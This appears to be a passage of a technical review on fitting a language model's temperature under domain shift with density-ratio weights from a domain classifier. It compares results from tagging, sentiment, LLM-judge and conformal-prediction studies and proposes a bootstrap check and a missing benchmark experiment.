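No experiments from 2025 or 2026 appear to vary the number of unlabelled target texts for importance-weighted temperature scaling. In the closest work on language models, Lin and colleagues used a domain classifier for conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability, here 90%. They calibrated on one subject of a multiple-choice test and evaluated on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects with each of 16 models.

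In their appendices, they vary the embedding network, the classifier, the score used to build the sets and the strength of a safety margin, but not the number of target questions, although they say the quality of the result depends on having enough of them. The 17 subjects have about 590 questions each, so a typical pair of subjects supplied about 1,180 texts for 384 dimensions. That is above Cover's limit for a linear classifier, but it provides only 1.5 target texts per dimension.

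Three embedding networks and three classifiers gave similar results, with coverage at or above 90% for most pairs. This is weak evidence that a temperature would be equally stable, because temperature scaling lacks the safety margin that makes the answer sets larger when a few questions dominate the weights. The similar results also do not show that the weights were accurate, since all the classifiers had the same limited number of questions.

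Afrin and Shihab vary the number of target examples from 4 to 1,024, but these examples are labelled and used to test whether a calibration map has failed.

*Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) varied the amount of unlabelled data in an experiment outside language models. Its method estimates the average outcome for people with given characteristics from labelled examples, a prediction model and unlabelled inputs. For one group in census income data, raising the number of unlabelled inputs from 500 to 10,500 narrowed the 95% confidence intervals, while their actual coverage stayed close to 95%. The variance again has two parts, one that shrinks with the number of labels and one that shrinks with the number of unlabelled inputs. The two sample sizes therefore also matter separately in practice, but the data were tabular and the experiment involved neither a domain classifier nor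 a temperature, so it gives little indication of how many texts an embedding requires.

### Testing one's own data

Without published figures, the practical course is to measure how the temperature changes with the amount of target data. This means drawing several random subsets at each of three sizes (an eighth, a quarter and a half of the target inputs) and repeating the whole procedure on each subset, including the choice of penalty and the calibration of the domain classifier. Comparing values of $1/T$ works better than comparing $T$, which becomes very large when accuracy is close to chance.

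If the average of $1/T$ still changes between half the target data and all of it, the domain classifier is still learning. In the example, the temperature fitted with a heavily regularised classifier would start near the source value of 1.21 and move towards 3.02 as target questions were added. If the average has levelled off and subsets of the same size give similar values, more target inputs of the same kind are unlikely to change the temperature much. Repeating the test on subsets of the labelled examples shows whether the number of labels is the limiting factor.

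The bootstrap can estimate how much of the temperature's uncertainty comes from the unlabelled target inputs and how much from the labelled examples. The first run resamples the target inputs with replacement, keeps the labelled examples fixed, and refits the temperature a few hundred times. The second resamples only the labelled examples. In the example with 25 target questions, $1/T$ is 0.33, and its standard error would be about 0.05 from the target questions and 0.20 from the labelled examples, so the firm should spend its money on labels.

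In the bootstrap, copies of the same text must stay in the same fold, or the held-out texts will include training texts. A resample also contains only about 63% of the distinct texts. A pool of 1,000 texts in 384 dimensions is above Cover's limit of 768, but a resample of it has about 632 distinct texts and falls below it. An unregularised classifier would then separate almost every resample, and the bootstrap would greatly exaggerate the noise. Small subsets have the same problem, which is another reason to reduce the dimensions first.

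Varying the random split also helps. When Afrin and Shihab repeated their analysis with ten different splits of the same questions, the average reduction in Brier score from ordinary Platt scaling ranged from 0.019 to 0.060. The method could therefore have looked three times as useful on one split as on another.

A stable temperature can still be wrong. With features unrelated to difficulty, every subset and every resample gives about 1.21, and adding target inputs makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. The test also cannot detect a change in the label probabilities, because such a change does not show up in unlabelled inputs. Only the spread across resamples is informative, not the average. Lin and colleagues found that the average nearly equalled the result on the full data, and point out that this is to be expected. Resampling also cannot create inputs that the sample lacks.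 If a tenth of target questions are about tax, a sample of 25 has a 7% chance of containing none.

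## Results on text and language models

No study appears to have fitted a language model's temperature using density ratios from a domain classifier. The closest experiments weighted the training sentences of a part-of-speech tagger, or used weights to fit a sentiment classifier's temperature, apply Platt scaling to stated probabilities, or set the threshold of a prediction set. Their results range from a clear improvement to no effect.

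### Part-of-speech tagging

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. In *Importance weighting and unsupervised domain adaptation of POS taggers*, Plank, Johannsen and Søgaard (2014) trained one on about 731,000 words of the Wall Street Journal and tested it on five kinds of web text: questions and answers, reviews, e-mails, blogs and newsgroup posts. They fitted a logistic regression to distinguish newspaper sentences from web sentences, and used its output to obtain the weights for training the tagger by five-fold cross-fitting.

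The classifier's features were the words themselves, clusters of similar words, or the parts of speech that Wiktionary lists for each word. Weighting did not significantly improve accuracy with any of these features in any of the five domains. Rescaling the weights or grouping them into quantiles did not help either.

Plank and colleagues used the classifier's probability $c(x)$ as the weight instead of the odds $c(x)/(1-c(x))$, so they did not quite test density ratios. Apart from a constant factor, $c(x)$ is a relative density ratio, so the weights were much flatter than the full ratios. In the example with easy and hard questions, a balanced pool gives $c$ values of 0.2 and 0.8. Using these as weights gives a temperature of 1.82 instead of 3.02.

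They also tried random weights, with 500 runs for each of three distributions, and no run improved accuracy significantly. Random weights are unrelated to a sentence's content, so in a corpus this large, the weighted data represent almost the same domain as equally weighted data. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that well-chosen weights could help.

Their explanation for the failure, that web text contains many words the tagger has not seen, has better support. In held-out newspaper text, 11.5% of the words were new to the tagger, compared with 22% to 30% in the web domains. To check whether these words caused the errors, they restricted each word to the parts of speech that Wiktionary allows for it, which helps only with unseen words. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points, a significant gain in all five domains. Weighting the newspaper sentences cannot produce this gain,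 because it adds no information about words that don't appear in them.

This problem affects a temperature less, because a temperature only has to match average confidence to average accuracy, while a tagger has to learn something about each word. The held-out newspaper text also contains unseen words, so giving more weight to the sentences with those words could show how overconfident the tagger is on unfamiliar vocabulary, though it would not make the tagger more accurate.

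### Product reviews

The best result on text comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested TransCal on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. The task was to classify the sentiment of a review, and the four products give 12 ordered pairs of source and target. TransCal improved on plain temperature scaling in ten pairs, tied in one and did worse in one, from books to DVDs. The table groups the pairs by type of product and gives the average ECE on the target:

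| Source → target | Pairs | No calibration | Temperature scaling | TransCal | Fitted on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within books and DVDs, or within electronics and kitchen | 4 | 19.5% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Books or DVDs → electronics or kitchen | 4 | 18.2% | 5.7% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Electronics or kitchen → books or DVDs | 4 | 12.3% | 16.5% | 9.6% | 2.2% |
| All pairs | 12 | 16.7% | 9.2% | 5.9% | 2.2% |

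About 70% of TransCal's total advantage over plain temperature scaling comes from the third row, where temperature scaling was worse than no calibration in all four pairs. In the other eight pairs, temperature scaling removed most of the error, and TransCal's average lead was only 1.5 points.

Moving between reviews of related products is a mild shift. The task, website and format stay the same, and many of the words that express satisfaction or disappointment apply to both novels and toasters. Most target reviews therefore resemble some source reviews in the ways that matter for the label. Wang and colleagues also computed the weights on features from a model adapted to both domains, which further increases the overlap. By contrast, moving from general-knowledge questions to legal ones can change the topic, difficulty and form of the question at once. The third row shows that even a mild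 shift can make a source temperature harmful.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the weights, because TransCal also flattens the weights, applies control variates and minimises ECE instead of log loss, and the review experiment did not test the weights alone. On the Office-Home pictures, the control variates helped more than the flattening with CDAN, but the flattening helped slightly more with two other adaptation methods. Wang and colleagues warn that the method may fall short if the domains remain very different after adaptation, or if either dataset is too small to estimate the weights well.

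### Language models as judges

Afrin and Shihab tested weighted calibration on language models in conditions much less favourable than these. A small language model answered 40 questions from each of eight domains: mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, yes/no questions, dialogue summaries, programming, common misconceptions and multi-step reasoning. Eight other open models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, judged each answer by stating the probability that it was correct. The eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of domains gave 448 transfers.

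They split the 40 questions in each domain into sets of 24 and 16. They fitted the calibration map on the 24 labelled source questions and tested it on 24 target questions. They trained the domain classifier to distinguish the texts of the same 24 source questions from those of the other 16 target questions. They clipped the resulting weights at their 95th percentile and used them for Platt scaling, but not for temperature scaling.

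The table gives the average Brier score on the target and the share of transfers in which the method did worse than the raw scores. The last row is a simple benchmark added for comparison.

| Method | Labels used | Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | none | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling | 24 source | 0.362 | 34% |
| Weighted Platt scaling | 24 source | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 source | 0.267 | 13% |
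| Temperature scaling, all other domains pooled | 168 source | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling on the target | 16 target | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling on the target | 16 target | 0.243 | 9% |
| Always reporting 50% | none | 0.250 | |

Weighting made no visible difference. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, so the weighted fit was almost the same as the unweighted one.

By contrast, labelling the 16 target questions and fitting a temperature to them gave the best result, with 9% of transfers worse than the raw scores. Afrin and Shihab emphasise the comparison with Platt scaling fitted on the source, which left 34% worse, but most of that difference comes from replacing Platt scaling with temperature scaling. A temperature fitted on the source left 13% worse, and the 95% intervals for the two temperature results, 2–26% with source labels and 0–24% with target labels,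 overlap almost completely.

Platt scaling probably did badly because it has an intercept, which can carry the source domain's accuracy over to the target. In 20% of the source fits, the slope was below 0.01, so the map gave every answer nearly the same probability, whatever the judge's score. Temperature scaling has no intercept and can only move probabilities towards or away from 50%.

In this experiment, nearly all of the benefit of temperature scaling came from moving the scores towards 50%. Reporting 50% for every answer would have lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 for the raw scores to 0.250, which is better than the result with the source temperature and only slightly worse than the result with the target temperature. The success of temperature scaling here is therefore weak evidence that a temperature carries useful information from one domain to another.

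The comparison with target labels also depends on the sample sizes. With only 24 source labels, even perfect weights would usually have left fewer effective labels than the 16 from the target. In the example with easy and hard questions, weighting reduces the effective sample size to 31%, so 24 source labels would be worth about seven target labels, while 2,000 would be worth more than 600. Sixteen target labels also give a noisy estimate, since an accuracy of 0.66, plus or minus one standard error, corresponds to temperatures from about 1.6 to 12. A firm with thousands of source labels and good weights could do better than one with 16 target labels.

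Other tests in the same study support target labels more clearly. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the raw Brier score was 0.299. Source-fitted Platt scaling worsened it by 0.018 on average and harmed 55% of transfers, while using 16 target labels improved it by 0.118. A calibration map fitted on the wrong domain can do more damage when the raw probabilities are better. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge tested, source-fitted Platt scaling worsened the score by 0.052, while target-fitted Platt scaling improved it by the same amount without harming any transfer.

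Afrin and Shihab repeated the main test with answers from a different small model. Weighted Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.067 and the unweighted version by 0.058, with widely overlapping intervals. In both tests the domain classifier used only the text of the questions, but the judges also saw a reference answer and the answer they were judging. The weights therefore could not reflect differences in the answers, such as length or style, which may affect how well a judge performs.

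Correcting for label shift did worse on average than using the raw scores, in both the main test and the repetition. The domains evidently differed in more than how often the answers were correct.

The study mainly tested whether the difference in accuracy between two domains predicts if a calibration map will transfer. The correlation between this difference and the change in Brier score was 0.25 in the main test (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) and 0.09 in the repetition. The study also derived a statistical test that uses labels from both domains to prove that a map has failed. The test never detected a failure with at most 16 target labels, and it detected only 13% of failures in simulations with 1,024 labels. A few target labels are therefore better used to fit a temperature than to prove that the old map is wrong.

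### Why the weights stayed equal

Afrin and Shihab conclude that the domains did not overlap, at least in their word-count features. Their evidence is that the domain classifier had a median AUROC of 1.0 and that their weighting code had worked on artificial shifts. The reported figures do not support this conclusion, because with only 40 training texts, both the perfect AUROC and the nearly equal weights can arise without any shift.

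To see why, suppose that no two of the 40 texts share a word. Like Afrin and Shihab, we fit a logistic regression with a standard penalty on large coefficients ($C = 1$ in common software), and scale each text's vector to length 1, as is usual for such features. Each training text then affects only its own score, apart from the intercept $b$, which all texts share. Let $c_{\text{src}}$ be the classifier's probability of "target" for a source text and $c_{\text{tgt}}$ the same probability for a target text. The best fit satisfies

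$$\log\frac{c_{\text{src}}}{1-c_{\text{src}}} = b - c_{\text{src}}, \qquad \log\frac{c_{\text{tgt}}}{1-c_{\text{tgt}}} = b + (1 - c_{\text{tgt}}), \qquad 24\,c_{\text{src}} = 16\,(1-c_{\text{tgt}}).$$

The solution is $c_{\text{src}} = 0.32$ and $c_{\text{tgt}} = 0.52$. Every target text scores higher than every source text, so the AUROC is 1.0. But all source texts have the same score, and therefore the same weight, so the effective sample size is 24 out of 24. These results don't depend on what the texts are about, and would be the same if we had chosen the source texts at random. A new text that shares no words with the others would get a probability of 0.40 whichever domain it came from, so the AUROC on held-out texts would be 0.5.

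Real questions share some words, which would make the weights slightly unequal, as in the reported 23.9. The calculation shows that a small sample and a penalty are enough to produce both reported figures. Cover's theorem explains the perfect separation, and the penalty keeps the weights nearly equal despite it.

A held-out AUROC would help settle the question, but the paper doesn't report one in the main text or the appendices. The average weight before normalisation would also help. It is 0.71 in the calculation above, but a classifier with good evidence that the domains do not overlap would give every source text a probability close to zero, so the average weight would also be close to zero.

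The tasks may well have overlapped too little for weighting to work anyway. A programming task looks nothing like a dialogue to be summarised, and a classifier trained on a few hundred texts could probably separate the two on held-out examples. Some other pairs are closer, such as yes/no questions and multi-step questions with a yes/no answer. The experiment cannot show which pairs overlap enough, because the classifier had too little text to produce informative weights for any of them.

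### Prediction sets

Lin and colleagues had far more text and obtained a better result, but on a different task. They used conformal prediction to build sets of answers that should include the correct one 90% of the time. Each labelled source question gets a score of 1 minus the model's probability for the correct answer, and the threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of these scores. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, for example, it contains every answer with a model probability of at least 15%.

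If source and target questions come from the same distribution, the set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time. This share, called coverage, can fall below 90% after a change of domain, because a threshold set on easy questions may be too strict for hard ones. Lin and colleagues therefore compute a percentile weighted by density ratios from a domain classifier.

They add a safeguard, an imaginary source question with an infinitely bad score. Its weight equals the largest weight of any real question. This raises the threshold, and it raises it more when the weights are uneven. They prove that the imaginary question's share of the total weight lies between

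$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}+1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}+1},$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. If the share exceeds 10%, no finite threshold reaches the 90th percentile, and the set has to include every possible answer. It follows that an effective sample size below 9 always produces such useless sets, while one above 81 never does. Between these values, the outcome depends on the largest weight. The method thus becomes more cautious as the effective sample size falls.

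The 272 pairs of subjects came from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects that has about 10,000 questions with six options each. The 16 models were older open ones such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A classifier based on decision trees used 384-dimensional embeddings to tell the subjects apart.

Without weights, every model had coverage well below 90% on some pairs of subjects, and several models fell short of 90% on more than half the pairs. The weighted method raised the median coverage for all 16 models and left fewer pairs below 90%, with modestly larger sets.

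Part of this gain may come from the safeguard rather than the weights. Lin and colleagues varied the weight of the imaginary question from zero to five times the default. Larger values gave higher coverage and larger sets, while values below the default could leave coverage too low when the shift was large. Coverage improved most where it had been lowest, which they take as evidence that the method does more than enlarge all the sets. But enlarging all the sets could have the same effect, since coverage of 70% has more room to rise than coverage of 95%. Comparing the method with a version that has equal weights and the same safeguard would show how much the weights contribute, but their main comparison is with standard conformal prediction.

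Better prediction sets do not imply better temperatures. If errors in the weights make a prediction set too large, its coverage is still at least 90%, and the set is only less informative. Errors in the temperature are harmful in either direction, because a value that is too high makes the model underconfident and one that is too low makes it overconfident. The safeguard for prediction sets also has no good equivalent for temperatures, since adding imaginary wrong answers to the weighted log loss would bias the temperature upward without making it safer.

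Good coverage also does not require calibrated confidence, because the threshold can be right even if the model assigns 95% confidence to answers that are correct 60% of the time. Lin and colleagues report coverage and set size, but not ECE, Brier score or log loss, and they leave combining their method with temperature scaling to future work.

Their weights also come from a classifier trained on the same source questions that it then weights. Their theory still holds, because it applies to any weights that do not depend on the target labels. However, the guarantee is only 90% minus a term that depends on how much the score distribution differs between the domains, and nobody can measure that term without target labels. When fitting a temperature, weights computed without cross-fitting would be biased.

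### Other tests from 2026

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, give an idea of how much is lost when the weights must be estimated. Their method either certifies that a question-answering system will answer at least a given share of target questions, with at most a given share of those answers wrong, or refuses to certify it. To estimate the density ratio, they sort questions into groups fixed in advance and compare each group's share in the two domains. In a simulation with 1,024 settings, the method certified 583 with exact weights but only 8 with estimated ones. It never certified a false guarantee in either case.

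On real questions, with Wikipedia passages as the source and news articles as the target, the method returned no result. A later analysis suggested that the system could not answer enough of the news questions within the permitted error rate, so better weights might not have changed the outcome. The large difference in the simulation is due to the method's strict guarantee. Fitting a temperature with estimated weights carries no such guarantee, so it always produces a result, even if the weights are not good enough.

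A classifier given only the questions cannot detect some changes of domain. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies models that are shown other participants' answers before giving their own. The questions are the same with and without this peer pressure, so every density ratio is 1. Weighting changed nothing in the experiments, even with advance knowledge of which questions would come with pressure. Including the other participants' messages in the input would turn this into covariate shift, but an attacker can choose new messages after seeing the estimated weights. A similar problem arises without an attacker when a firm changes its instructions to the model. If no source answer was produced with the new instructions, the source and target inputs do not overlap, and the firm has to run the model on the source questions again.

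In other cases, confidence carries too little information. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) finds that on very difficult biomedical questions, confidence separates right from wrong answers hardly better than chance (AUROC of about 0.5), and concludes that corrections such as density-ratio weighting are fundamentally insufficient. This holds for deciding which questions need a search for further documents, since a temperature cannot supply a missing ranking, but it is too strong for calibration. In the example with easy and hard questions, confidence also cannot rank answers, yet the correct weights lower it from 88% to the true average of 66%.

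Much recent work tries to make confidence more robust instead of reweighting the source examples. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) bases confidence on whether a model's repeated answers agree. When calibrated on mathematics problems in some languages and tested on problems in others, the method had an ECE of 8%, compared with 14% for token probabilities. It also did better on average when transferred between sets of mathematics problems and between sets of general questions. Because temperatures transfer poorly, Jin and colleagues train the model together with a more flexible version of the temperature. Both approaches could be combined with density-ratio weights, but neither result shows whether the weights would help.

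### The missing comparison

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report the basic experiment, which would compare three temperatures for the same language model and the same change of domain: one fitted on source labels without weights, one fitted on the same labels with weights from a held-out domain classifier, and one fitted on target labels. Weighted temperatures also appear untested for free-form answers, for reasoning models, and with a language model's own hidden states as features. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than those tested by Afrin and Shihab and by Lin and colleagues, and their confidence may respond differently to a change of domain.

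A first version would not require running any language model, because Lin and colleagues used questions and logits that other researchers had already made public. One could use these to fit all three temperatures for each of the 16 models on each of the 272 pairs of subjects. Fitting the target temperature would require labelled questions that are not in the test set. With about 590 questions per subject, it would be sensible to reduce the embeddings to perhaps 20 dimensions and to use cross-fitting. The 4,352 combinations would not be independent, because they come from only 17 subjects and many of the models are related, so one should compute the uncertainty by resampling whole subjects and models.
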